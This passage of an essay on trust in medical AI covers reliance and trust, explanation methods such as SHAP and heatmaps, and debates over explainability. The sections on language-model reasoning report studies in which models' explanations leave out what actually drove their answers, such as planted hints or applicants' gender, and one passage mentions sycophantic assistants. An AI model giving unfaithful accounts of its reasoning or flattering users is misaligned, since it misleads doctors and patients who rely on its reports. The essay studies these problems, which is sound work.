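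Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering what trust is for. He draws on Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, who explain trust and trustworthiness by their function, which is to help people overcome their vulnerabilities. Trust can do this only if the trusted party responds to it. When the patient tells his dermatologist that he is counting on her to remember the blood thinners, he gives her a further reason to remember them. A classifier will give his mole the same score whether or not he trusts it. Al uses this difference to answer the objection that people already trust animals and institutions. He says those could respond to trust, whereas narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks, cannot.

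A language model responds to what its user writes, so its answer will probably change if a patient types that he is frightened and depending on it. Al's argument is about narrow AI and may not cover such a system. But he could reply that the change has to be of the right kind, because an answer that became more reassuring without becoming more careful would leave the patient more vulnerable than before. An experimenter could test whether a particular assistant becomes more careful when someone depends on it. Al also wants people to direct their trust to those they can hold responsible for it, and an assistant that passed the test would still not meet that condition.

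### The case for it

Some philosophers defend trust in medical AI by starting from discretion, the authority to answer a question that no rule settles in advance. On this account, a clinician trusts a tool when she is disposed to let it answer a question that matters, both because she expects it to do well and because it ought to, given its purpose. The dermatologist who used to estimate the chance of malignancy herself now largely replaces her estimate with the tool's 0.8. The tool cannot owe her anything, but the people who built and installed it can, and by inviting her to use it they take on an obligation to see that it does its job.

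This is a good answer to the comparison with the sun, since nobody designed the sun or encouraged anyone to depend on it. It also yields practical tests. The dermatologist can ask which question she has handed over to the tool, whether there are good reasons for doing so, and whether she knows those reasons. Her trust would be unsound if, for example, the hospital were secretly using records from the tool to rank its doctors. She can also ask whether the tool is still used only for that question. A score meant to estimate the chance of cancer may gradually come to determine who gets an operation.

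The account explains why she would feel wronged, and not merely disappointed, if the developer had concealed poor results on dark skin. Hatherley could accept nearly all of this, because he too looks to designers and hospitals when something goes wrong. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call her attitude trust in the tool or trust in the people who act through it. Either way, it falls short of specific trust, because she has given the tool one question about moles with a certain appearance and does not expect it to consider this man's needs. In Holland and Stocks's terms, she relies on the tool and has a moral claim against its makers. Calling her attitude reliance need not leave out that claim, since a patient who merely relies on a pathology laboratory can also complain if the laboratory is careless.

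*Intentional machines* (2022) tries to supply the missing motives. It divides trust in medical AI into reliability, competence and intentions, and argues that AI systems manifest "technically mediated intentions". Zanotti and colleagues observe that this weakens the concept of an intention. The weaker concept still describes something real. A developer who thinks a missed melanoma is far worse than a needless biopsy may set the tool's alarm threshold low, while one selling to a buyer who wants fewer biopsies may set it high. Even if the two tools distinguished benign from malignant moles equally well, a doctor would have good reason to ask whose priorities she was adopting.

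But the developer formed these intentions before the man with the mole walked in, and they concern patients in general. A defender could say that hospital protocols also express general intentions, and patients trust hospitals. But a hospital employs people who can depart from the protocol when it doesn't suit a patient. A tool could offer that flexibility only if someone had the job of overruling it.

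As a compromise, Zanotti and colleagues propose treating trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a common core. They would use "trustworthy AI" to capture the ethically relevant and value-laden aspects of how people design and use AI systems. This avoids attributing goodwill to software. It also means that showing a tool to be trustworthy in their sense is no reason to trust it as one trusts a doctor.

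### Distrust

If only agents can be trusted, then it seems nobody can distrust a machine, and a patient who says he distrusts a scoring system is making the same mistake as one who says he trusts it. Defenders of a wider concept of trust consider this a serious problem for the restriction, because distrust is one of the ordinary ways people object to a machine.

Paaßen and colleagues describe a health insurer that uses a system to estimate a person's risk of many illnesses, and raises a customer's premium based on the estimates. Independent agencies have certified the system. The customer may still be justified in distrusting it, even if its estimates are accurate, because the company would profit from overestimated risks. Calling the system "unreliable" would not describe her concern. Paaßen and colleagues call this kind of justified wariness healthy distrust.

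Hatherley or Al could reply that she should distrust the insurer. This reply is easier to make if distrust is, as Paaßen and colleagues define it, a stance towards the way people use a system in a particular setting. She would have less to worry about if a hospital used the same estimates in a screening programme. But people often don't know whose decisions shaped an output, and until they find out, "I distrust this system" may be the most accurate thing they can say. Saying it doesn't commit them to the view that specific trust is possible. A patient has reason to be wary of a tool if nobody considered his interests, even if the tool has no motives.

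Paaßen and colleagues argue that healthy distrust needs a basis, so it always depends on trusting something else. A doctor can distrust a diagnosis that conflicts with her own experience. A computer scientist with no medical knowledge might distrust it because of an artefact in the image. The patient usually has neither kind of knowledge. Workplace rules may also require the doctor to follow a result she distrusts. Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that distrust can keep people from using AI systems that would benefit them, but think the delay is worth it for many current uses.

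They also take a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann between risk, which comes with one's own decisions, and danger, which comes from outside. Where umbrellas exist, a person who leaves hers at home runs a risk of getting wet, but where there are none, rain is a danger. The dermatologist who decides to use a tool takes a risk, but for a patient who had no say, her use of the tool is a danger. Luhmann connects trust with risk, so on his view it makes no sense to expect such a patient to trust the tool. It would begin to make sense if she told him about the tool and let him refuse its use.

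### General trust, and assistants that express concern

Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes what seems to be the nearest thing to general trust that people have towards objects. A climber who trusts her rope puts its reliability out of her mind, and a person who trusts an online calendar goes to the appointments it lists. Ferrario and colleagues, as summarised by Zanotti and colleagues, give a similar account of doctors. A physician at first keeps updating her beliefs about an AI system's performance, and she begins to trust it when she stops checking and simply relies on it.

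Like general trust, this attitude involves no vigilance, but the climber trusts the rope only to do what ropes are for, and she will stop trusting it if it frays. The attitude Nguyen describes is therefore a settled form of reliance. It can be reasonable when a tool has a long record and changes slowly. A doctor has less justification for no longer checking a language model, because the company may replace the model without her knowing.

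*The Value of Trust* distinguishes trust that follows the evidence from trust that goes beyond it, and argues that trust should normally follow the evidence. Whether a tool warrants general trust therefore normally depends on its test results, which cover only particular tasks. A classifier's excellent results on moles are not evidence that it can classify rashes, let alone break bad news. A general-purpose assistant has a much wider scope, but Paaßen and colleagues argue that the traditional notion of reliability breaks down for such systems, because people use them far beyond the purpose of their training. Testing therefore covers the smallest share of possible uses for the systems broad enough to invite general trust.

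A patient cannot test his GP in every situation, but knowing her character for twenty years gives him some reason to think she will not abandon him. A developer might likewise train an AI assistant to behave consistently across many situations, and a long record of such behaviour would be some evidence of how it would behave in new ones. That record would not show that the assistant will remain available, because the company can withdraw it or raise its price. If that happened, a dying man who relied on it would have no one he could accuse of betrayal, unless the company had promised him it would not do so.

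People more easily feel general trust in assistants that converse and express concern. Everett and colleagues explain that people form impressions of competence and morality from very little information, and do the same with AI. Studies in their review link trust in healthcare chatbots to how authentic the chatbots seem. In one meta-analysis, a system's performance predicted trust less strongly for chatbots and social robots than for algorithms in general and automated vehicles. According to a preprint, people see sycophantic AI tools, which tell them what they want to hear, as more intelligent and more moral.

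An expression of concern is evidence that help will follow only if it is more likely when help will follow than when it won't. The GP's "I'll come tonight if you need me" is good evidence because she has kept such promises before and would have to explain herself if she didn't come. If an assistant writes "I'm here for you" to every distressed user, the sentence is equally likely whether or not anyone will help this one. In the terms used earlier for the photograph of the mole, it multiplies the odds by 1. A dying man awake at three in the morning may still find real comfort in the conversation, and may reasonably rely on the assistant to answer him, but the comfort doesn't make him any safer.

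A high score on a trust questionnaire does not show that the user is safe, or even which attitude he has. Everett and colleagues note that one widely used scale for trust in automation combines "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" into a single score. The first statement concerns reliance, while the second is closer to specific trust. Some other scales separate the two, and one 19-item questionnaire also covers the trustworthiness of the developers separately. General trust, as Holland and Stocks describe it, is not among the dimensions of the scales that Everett and colleagues list.

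People's behaviour is also a poor guide to their trust. In a cross-cultural preprint that Everett and colleagues describe, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. In other cases, people say they trust a system but don't use it. Everett and colleagues conclude that it matters more for AI to be trustworthy than for people to trust it, and that blind trust is the wrong goal. They cite harmful over-trust in tasks such as making risky financial decisions and telling enemy combatants from civilians.

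### The dermatologist, her patient and the tool

The dermatologist can rely on the tool's score of 0.8 as an estimate of the chance of malignancy if the developer tested the tool on patients much like hers, the hospital has checked it since installing it, and the label describes its known weaknesses. Whether she also needs an explanation of the score is a separate question. If the developer has misled her about the tests, she has a moral complaint against the developer, as the discretionary account implies.

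Hatherley fears that this kind of reliance will displace trust in doctors. He thinks patients will go on trusting the physician who interprets a tool if it is only an instrument like a stethoscope. But if AI systems come to outperform clinicians at diagnosis, prognosis and choice of treatment, he thinks clinicians will be obliged to defer to them, and patients will depend on something they cannot trust. In the case of the mole, even if the dermatologist accepts the tool's 0.8 without question, she still has to find out what surgery or a delay would mean for this man. Hatherley's fear becomes more realistic if the tool also recommends the treatment and the clinic gives her so little time that she just passes the recommendation on.

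The patient can rely on the tool indirectly, because his clinician and the hospital have grounds for relying on it. He places his specific trust in the clinician, and he doesn't need general trust in anyone to have a mole removed. If the clinic adds an assistant that interviews him beforehand, it may learn about his brother and put this in the clinician's notes, which would help her deserve his trust. The assistant may also tell him that it understands how hard the waiting must be, but the clinic has to telephone him if the biopsy result is late.

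Self-interest could also lead her to follow the tool's advice without relying on it. Everett and colleagues report that people judge an AI system's unfair decision less harshly when they benefit from it, and are more willing to cheat in a die-rolling task when they can delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. A dermatologist with a full operating list might welcome a score of 0.1 without considering whether it was right.

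The accounts differ most over specific trust:

| Attitude | What it requires | Hatherley and Al | Discretionary account | *Intentional machines* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Competent, predictable performance, with evidence from similar cases | Yes; they object only to trust | Yes, and the makers owe the user a tool that does its job | Yes; reliability and competence are two of its three aspects of trust |
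| Specific trust | Someone who takes account of this person's needs and is answerable for doing so | No; a tool has no motives or obligations and cannot respond to trust | Only in a weaker sense; a clinician can trust a tool with a limited question | Perhaps, through its makers' intentions, but these concern patients as a class |
| General trust | Grounds for feeling safe whatever comes up | No, for the same reasons | No; discretion always has limits | Doubtful; the makers' intentions cover only the uses they planned for |

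## What an explanation tells its user about an output

A dermatologist who sees a score of 0.8 for a mole may want to know why it is so high, and software can offer several kinds of explanation. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) separates local explanations, which concern one output, from global ones, which present a model's general logic. It also lists counterfactuals, confidence scores and similar past cases.

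Lu's *Clinical decision support* describes a mock-up that researchers used to compare several kinds of explanation. The participants were medical professionals, who had to confirm or reject prescriptions. If such a tool recommends rejecting a prescription, a local explanation might give the patient's poor kidney function as the main reason, while a global one might list the facts that usually matter most across all patients. A counterfactual might indicate that the tool would have accepted half the dose. An example-based explanation might show earlier prescriptions that pharmacists rejected.

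An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what determined the output, and plausible if it seems reasonable to its reader. Suppose that doctors had circled suspicious moles in ink before taking the training photographs, and that the tool learned to raise its score when it detected ink. The explanation "ink near the mole" would then be faithful but alarming, while "irregular border" would be plausible but false. The dermatologist can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but someone has to experiment on the tool to judge faithfulness.

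### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a score among the tool's inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a leading method. SHAP uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a payout fairly among players who earned it together.

Take an invented tool that looks for only two risk signs, A and B. It scores a mole at 0.1 if it finds neither sign, 0.4 if it finds only A, 0.3 if it finds only B, and 0.8 if it finds both. The man's mole has both, so the explanation has to divide a rise of 0.7 between them. How much each sign adds depends on which one comes first, and Shapley's rule is to try every order and take the average:

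| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B first, then A | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A's share is 0.4 and B's is 0.3, which together make up the whole rise. For a tool with *M* inputs, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, where |S| is the number of inputs in the set and *f*(*S*) is the score when the tool has only those inputs. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly that set comes before *i*, and the second is how much adding *i* to the set changes the score. With two inputs, both fractions are 1/2.

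Lundberg and Lee justify the rule with a theorem that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of shares, only this one satisfies three conditions. The shares and the starting value must add up to the score, an absent input must get a share of zero, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes and that input's contribution stays the same or grows. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) points out that the calculation becomes computationally demanding because the number of sets doubles with each new input. Thirty inputs give more than a billion sets, so programs usually estimate the shares.

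The shares do not show how the signs interact. Alone, A adds 0.3 and B adds 0.2. The remaining 0.2 appears only when they occur together, and the rule splits it equally between them. Suppose a second tool scores 0.5 for A alone and 0.4 for B alone, and otherwise matches the first. Its signs do not interact, yet it gives the same shares, 0.4 and 0.3. If the dermatologist looks again and decides that B was only an effect of the lighting, the first tool's score should drop to 0.4 and the second's to 0.5. A clinic that removes moles scoring above 0.45 would then operate on the man if it used the second tool, but not if it used the first.

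The shares also don't show whether either sign causes disease. If A is the ink ring, a share of 0.4 correctly describes what raised the score, but washing off the ink won't make the mole safer. The shares don't show how often a score of 0.8 is right, either. In the clinic described earlier, where few suspicious moles are malignant, that score is much too high, but the explanation would look the same.

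The example also assumed an obvious way to remove a sign. Every patient has an age, so a program that removes it has to put another value in its place. Lundberg and Lee average the tool's output over the values the missing input might have, given the known inputs. Other programs substitute a fixed baseline value, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes how such choices lead to different Shapley values for the same prediction. If half of all moles have sign A and half have sign B, independently, the averaging method starts from 0.4 instead of 0.1 and gives A 0.225 and B 0.175. Both sets of shares are correct, but one compares the man's mole with a mole that has neither sign and the other with an average mole, so a bar chart of the shares is hard to interpret if it leaves out the starting point.

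Correlated inputs cause a worse problem. *The Explanation Game* (2019) presents a simple model for which SHAP gives substantial credit to an input that the model doesn't use. This can happen when two signs, A and B, always occur together. Knowing one is then as good as knowing the other, so the averaging method gives B half the credit even if the tool uses only A. Treating the inputs as independent avoids this, but then the program averages over combinations of signs that no patient has.

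### Heatmaps

A photograph has no ready-made list of signs, so a heatmap instead colours the regions that affected the tool's score. One common method, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the network, where each cell of a coarse grid summarises one region of the image. The program measures how strongly each pattern in that layer affects the score, uses those measurements as weights to add up the patterns in each cell, and enlarges the result to cover the photograph. At best, the map is evidence of where the tool found what raised the score. A bright patch over the edge of a mole does not show whether the shape, the colour or a trace of ink was responsible.

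A map can also cover the right place without being faithful. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) points out that a classifier may use evidence from both inside and outside a lesion. In one collection of brain scans, earlier researchers could predict the type of tumour from parts of the image that did not show it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a map should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others. Looking at a map can't establish whether it meets this standard, but one test is to hide regions and see whether the output changes.

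Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, ran this test on models that answer questions about chest X-rays in words. They covered each square of a 16-by-16 grid in turn, recorded how far the answer shifted, and compared the result with the model's heatmap. For three versions of the medical model MedGemma, the squares that the heatmap marked as important tended to affect the answer slightly less than the others. On a second set of X-rays, a square's importance on the heatmap had almost no relation to its effect on the answer. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so a map of the image could hardly explain its answers. The heatmaps of two ordinary X-ray classifiers, used as controls, matched radiologists' outlines much better than chance, so the problem may lie more with these language-based models than with heatmaps in general.

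Even for ordinary classifiers, a heatmap may not help a doctor recognise a wrong output. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. On a Stanford benchmark, the brightest point of the better classifier's heatmap fell inside the correct area for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The researchers then measured how strongly each heatmap was concentrated on the chest and tested whether this helped to separate right outputs from wrong ones.

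Knowing how much an explanation map concentrated on the chest added almost nothing to the classifier's own confidence as a predictor of errors. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the gain was at most 0.011. For one classifier, once confidence was taken into account, a map concentrated on the chest was associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi. A rule of thumb learned in one hospital would therefore have misled a doctor in the other. Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, and a radiologist looking at the map might notice things it misses. But Chapagai and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to doubt that the map can reveal errors. In one common type of network, the map is an exact rearrangement of the score, so if the network mistakes a rib shadow for a tumour, the map highlights the shadow. The map therefore isn't independent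 evidence about whether the score is right.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the recommendation. The program usually searches for the smallest change that moves the score across the threshold for action. Suppose the clinic with the first two-sign tool removes moles that score above 0.35. Without A, the score would be 0.3, so the explanation would be that the tool would not have recommended surgery if A had been absent. Without B, the score would be 0.4 and the tool would still recommend surgery. This explanation is more useful to the dermatologist than the two shares because it shows her which sign to check again.

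The change needed to reverse a recommendation depends on the threshold. At 0.45, removing either sign would reverse it, so a program that displays only one counterfactual would give the false impression that the other sign is unimportant. At 0.25, removing either sign alone would not reverse it. The smallest change needed may also be impossible, such as making the patient ten years younger.

The more serious danger is that a reader may mistake a statement about the tool for one about the patient. "With a lower blood pressure, this patient would have counted as low-risk" describes how the tool's output changes when someone enters a different number. A drug that lowers the patient's blood pressure may reduce his actual risk by much more or much less than that change suggests, or not at all.

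### Similar past cases

To find similar cases, a program typically takes the list of numbers that a late layer of the network produces for the man's photograph, finds the stored photographs with the closest lists, and shows them with their diagnoses. The dermatologist can compare the images herself, which she can't do with a column of weights, and may notice that all the supposedly similar moles belong to much older patients.

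The past cases a tool shows with its output are evidence of what happened to patients it represents in a similar way. The tool may treat images as similar because of the lighting or the camera, and the stored diagnoses may be wrong. A few examples are also weak evidence about frequency. If 80 of every 100 similar moles were malignant, three picked at random would all be malignant 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A dermatologist who saw only those three could easily forget that one in five similar moles is benign. Showing how many of the 100 most similar moles were malignant would be more informative.

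### Confidence scores

A confidence score estimates how likely an output is to be correct. The tool's score of 0.8 can serve as one if the developer has checked such scores against known diagnoses. Another measure is the margin, the distance between the score and the threshold. A program can also run the classifier on slightly altered copies of the image and check whether the outputs agree.

In Chapagai and colleagues' tests, the margin was the best single warning of error in five of the six combinations of classifier and site. Given one correct and one incorrect positive finding, the correct one had the larger margin about two times in three, which is better than chance but far from reliable. Warnings were badly needed because only 34% to 53% of the positive findings were right. In Hanoi, keeping the more confident half of one classifier's findings cut the share of false findings from 57%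 to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps cut it only to 50%.

A classifier's confidence is misleading when the patients or equipment change. One classifier detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the hospital where it was trained, but under 1% at Stanford with the same threshold. It still ranked Stanford patients with fluid above those without it fairly well, but nearly all the patients with fluid scored below the threshold. A hospital could correct this with its own test cases, but an individual doctor would see only a confident negative.

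Language models can also state their confidence as a number. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) describe a question about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini answered it with a confidence of 85 out of 100, but chose a different answer when given a paraphrase of the question that was meant to keep every clinical detail.

### Reasons written by a language model

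A language model needs no separate explanation method, because it writes its reasons the same way it writes everything else, with each word depending on the text before it. The reasons can have determined the answer only if they came first, and even then the model might have given the same answer whatever reasons it wrote. A doctor can still check whether the stated facts are true and whether they support the diagnosis, and a good argument is useful to her even if it didn't determine the model's answer. But she can't tell from reading it whether something else did.

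*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's explanation can omit a factor that affected its output. The experimenters gave GPT-3.5 two invented applicants for a nursing job. It preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man 74% of the time, and its explanations cited skills, personality and age. When the experimenters swapped only the applicants' genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned gender.

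To measure this, they estimate how far the model's answers shift when an experimenter removes or changes each fact in a question, and how often the model's explanations cite that fact as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two. It is 1 if the explanations cite facts in step with their influence, and around 0 if there is no relation. On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These estimates are rough, and the plausible range for Claude was 0.01 to 0.59.

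One question was about long-term treatment for a 19-year-old with anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but the explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had much less effect.

Later studies using a simpler test report even lower figures. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 100 exam questions and quote the passage behind each step of their reasoning. When the experimenters blanked out one of these passages, the answer changed about 10% of the time. Bolla and colleagues tested six models on 150 questions and found that removing a cited concept changed the answer in 23.3% of cases.

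The other 90% or 77% of the reasons were not necessarily false. If the clinic with the two-sign tool removes every mole that scores above 0.25, the recommendation stands without A (0.3) and without B (0.4). The test would therefore count both signs as unused, although together they raised the score from 0.1 to 0.8. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one passage at a time gives only a lower bound. Redundant clues might also explain why cited concepts in Bolla and colleagues' study mattered less often for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models took shortcuts and rationalised them afterwards, but easy questions may just contain more redundant clues.

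Experiments with hints are more convincing, because the experimenter knows what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The three models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's mentioned it in about half of cases. Similarly, a doctor who types "I think this is eczema" could receive a well-argued case for eczema that doesn't mention that her suggestion influenced the answer.

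Models differ widely in how often their reasoning acknowledges that a hint changed their answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models on 498 general and scientific questions and found rates between 40% and 90%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the final answer would miss most of them.

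Measurements of faithfulness are uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because every test is a proxy with its own assumptions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that stated reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, for example if the hint directs the model to real features of the case that then determine its answer. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false explanation. But if the explanation omits the hint, the doctor with the eczema patient may still believe she has an independent second opinion.

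Plausibility is easier to achieve. Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the models' responses to 30 questions from patients. The physicians found clear differences in quality between the three models, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. The groups were very small and used somewhat different criteria, but the result fits the worry that a fluent answer impresses readers who cannot check it.

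### Mattioli and Pelillo's principles

Mattioli and Pelillo propose three principles for explanations in medical AI. An explanation must support intervention, because doctors want to change the course of a disease as well as predict it. It must fit its audience, since a physician may need causal detail, a patient a narrative in everyday language, and a regulator something to audit. Researchers must also test directly whether explanations improve or distort trust, instead of inferring trust from a tool's accuracy or its users' satisfaction.

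They apply the principles to two examples. The first is an accurate breast cancer classifier that explains its outputs with heatmaps on mammograms. In their view, a bright region shows the physician only that a place in the image correlates with the output, not why it supports the diagnosis. Every user also gets the same map, whatever they need to know. The second is a pneumonia detector that generates a slightly altered version of the patient's chest X-ray that would have led to the opposite diagnosis. The physician can compare the two images to see what change was enough to reverse the output. Its developers also ran a user study that measured trust separately from satisfaction with the explanation.

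The comparison is fair when the question is what changed the output. A heatmap might highlight the lower left lung, while the altered X-ray might show that clearing a cloudy patch there would have reversed the diagnosis. But the altered image supports intervention only in a limited sense, because it shows how the classifier responds to a different picture and doesn't show which antibiotic would clear the patient's lung. The network that generates the image may also change several things at once, some of them too subtle to see. The user study recruited non-experts, so by the second principle the study can't show that the explanation suits radiologists.

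Mattioli and Pelillo acknowledge that they did not systematically evaluate existing methods against their criteria. Their preference for the altered X-rays is therefore based on what such images could show a physician in principle. Philosophers also still dispute whether an accurate tool needs to explain its outputs. To compare the two methods fairly, researchers would have to use both with the same classifier and the same radiologists, and include cases that the classifier gets wrong.

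## Whether trust in a tool requires explanations

Suppose the developer has tested the skin-lesion tool thoroughly, but nobody can explain why it gave the man's mole a score of 0.8. Baron (2025) argues in *Trust, Explainability and AI* that the kinds of trust that suit an AI system do not require anyone to be able to explain it. Some of his opponents think it is inappropriate to trust an opaque tool. Much of the disagreement is about what a record of good results can establish by itself.

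### Baron's argument

Baron distinguishes seven kinds of trust and sorts them into strong and moderate ones. Strong trust includes an expectation that the other party will act from good will or moral commitment. Moderate trust adds less to reliance. A person may simply stop questioning the thing she relies on, for example, or give it authority over a decision. With the details he gave in an interview for ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an Australian radio programme, his argument runs as follows:

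1. Strong trust is reasonable only if one understands why the other party acts, since otherwise one cannot tell whether good will is behind it. Explainability is therefore plausibly necessary for strong trust.
2. Present AI systems lack the kind of mind that good will and moral commitment require, so strong trust does not suit them.
3. Moderate trust is reasonable when there is good evidence that the system performs well across the relevant range of cases.
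4. People can get this evidence by comparing the system's outputs with what turns out to be true, without looking inside it.
5. Explainability is therefore not necessary for the kinds of trust that suit AI.

The conclusion does not depend on step 1. A patient may come to believe in his GP's good will from twenty years of her conduct, while knowing little about how she reaches her decisions. If that is enough for strong trust, step 1 is false, but then explainability is necessary in even fewer cases. Steps 3 and 4 matter most to the argument.

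Baron gives the example of an alien device that someone finds in a field. It recommends recipes, and nobody can explain it even in principle. After using it for long enough, the finder learns that she likes its recommendations, and Baron thinks she can then rely on it. An explanation would make this easier, but he doesn't consider it necessary.

The device is an unusually easy case because its owner finds out about every recommendation at dinner, and a bad one only spoils a meal. The dermatologist learns late or never about the melanomas she leaves in place. Baron's answer for medical tools is to rely on measured accuracy in varied groups of patients rather than one user's impressions. But somebody then has to organise the measurements, including long follow-up of patients with low scores.

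Baron adds that people stop questioning a system partly by choice, often because constant doubt would get in the way of using it. This explains why a busy doctor stops checking a tool, but only the tool's track record can justify her doing so, because her being busy doesn't make its mistakes any rarer.

His conclusion also applies only to trust. He thinks that if Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, used an opaque system to calculate that someone owed it a large debt, that person should get an explanation good enough to let them challenge the decision. He also suggests that society might be morally healthier if people insisted on understanding complex systems, despite some loss of efficiency.

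### Fan's objection

Baron claims that people can appropriately trust unexplainable AI systems if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so, meaning past results that make similar results reasonable to expect in future. Ning Fan replied in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Fan's objection is that the opacity of these systems disqualifies them as appropriate objects of trust. Robertson defends Baron's claim and thinks the case for it is stronger than Fan allows.

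It is not always obvious whether an inductive basis is sound. In the earlier example of the ink rings, suppose that doctors at the hospital that supplied the test photographs had circled 80% of the melanomas and 10% of the benign moles. A tool that flagged every inked mole and no others would catch 80% of the melanomas and pass over 90% of the benign moles. Testing the tool on more photographs from the same hospital would confirm these figures, however many the developer collected. In a clinic that uses no ink, the tool would flag nothing. Someone who sides with Fan could say that no record is a sound basis until people know what the tool responds to.

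A supporter of Baron could answer that a test in a clinic without ink would expose the failure at once, without any explanation. But the developer would have to think of that test, or choose the right clinic by luck. A heatmap that was bright over the ink would have suggested the test, which would then show whether the tool works without ink, as the heatmap alone could not. Opacity therefore increases the amount and variety of testing needed for a sound basis for trust, but does not make one impossible. On this point Robertson and Baron have the better argument, at least for tools that developers can test widely.

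The philosopher Thomas Mitchell argues more modestly that opacity should not entirely prevent people from trusting AI, though he does not try to answer other objections to trusting it. He compares opaque AI to the intuition of human experts, who often cannot say how they reached a judgement. A participant in *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, an interview study about diagnosing rare diseases, likewise remarked that many clinical experts "are black boxes too". Peters (2024) argues similarly in *Living with Uncertainty* that people can trust AI-based science as a source of knowledge without full transparency.

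The comparison is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete explanation, since no doctor could give one of her own judgement, but it is weaker against someone who wants a partial one. A dermatologist who can't say how she recognised a melanoma can still answer questions about it, such as whether she noticed the ink. Her colleagues also have similar eyes and training, so they know roughly where she is likely to err, whereas a classifier may fail on a photograph that wouldn't fool any human. Mitchell's claim is compatible with this difference, because he can accept that opacity is a reason to trust a tool less.

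### Reliability from testing and expert practice

If explanations are not necessary, something else has to justify relying on a tool. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) treat trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as good will or responsibility. They compare two ways of justifying the reliance. The first is transparency, which means revealing enough of an algorithm's workings to support belief in its outputs. The second is computational reliabilism, which bases the justification on how people designed, tested and debated the algorithm, without requiring access to its inner workings. On this view, an algorithm is reliable if it produces outputs of scientific value more often than not.

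Durán and Pozzi describe three kinds of evidence for reliability. The first is technical performance, which covers accuracy, error rates, and how the developers collected and stored their data. The second is scientific practice, which covers how medical knowledge enters the algorithm or its training data. The third is the scrutiny a result receives from other researchers and regulators before people accept it. For example, an AI system from BenevolentAI identified the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Scientists could debate the drug's risks without knowing how the system worked internally. Other researchers warned that it might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team that had used the system agreed that doctors should be cautious with those patients.

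"More often than not" is too low a standard for medicine. In a clinic where one suspicious mole in twenty is malignant, a program that called every mole benign would be right 95% of the time and miss every melanoma. Durán and Pozzi deliberately leave open what makes an output scientifically valid, so a hospital that adopts their approach must decide which errors matter and how many it can tolerate.

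They also ask whether doctors are entitled to go on relying on a system that usually agrees with cancer specialists, and so still counts as reliable, after it declares a patient with cancer healthy. One miss is consistent with a good record, since a tool with 90% sensitivity misses one melanoma in ten. If the tool missed five of the next ten, the hospital should stop believing the 90% figure, because a tool with that sensitivity would miss five or more out of ten less than twice in a thousand such runs. After a single miss, the hospital can't tell from the numbers whether it was bad luck or the start of a pattern, but an explanation of the miss might show which.

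Durán and Pozzi call another problem "the tyranny of the few". When only a few indicators of reliability are available, each has too much influence. A hospital that knows only a tool's overall accuracy may judge it very differently from one that has also seen its results for patients with dark skin.

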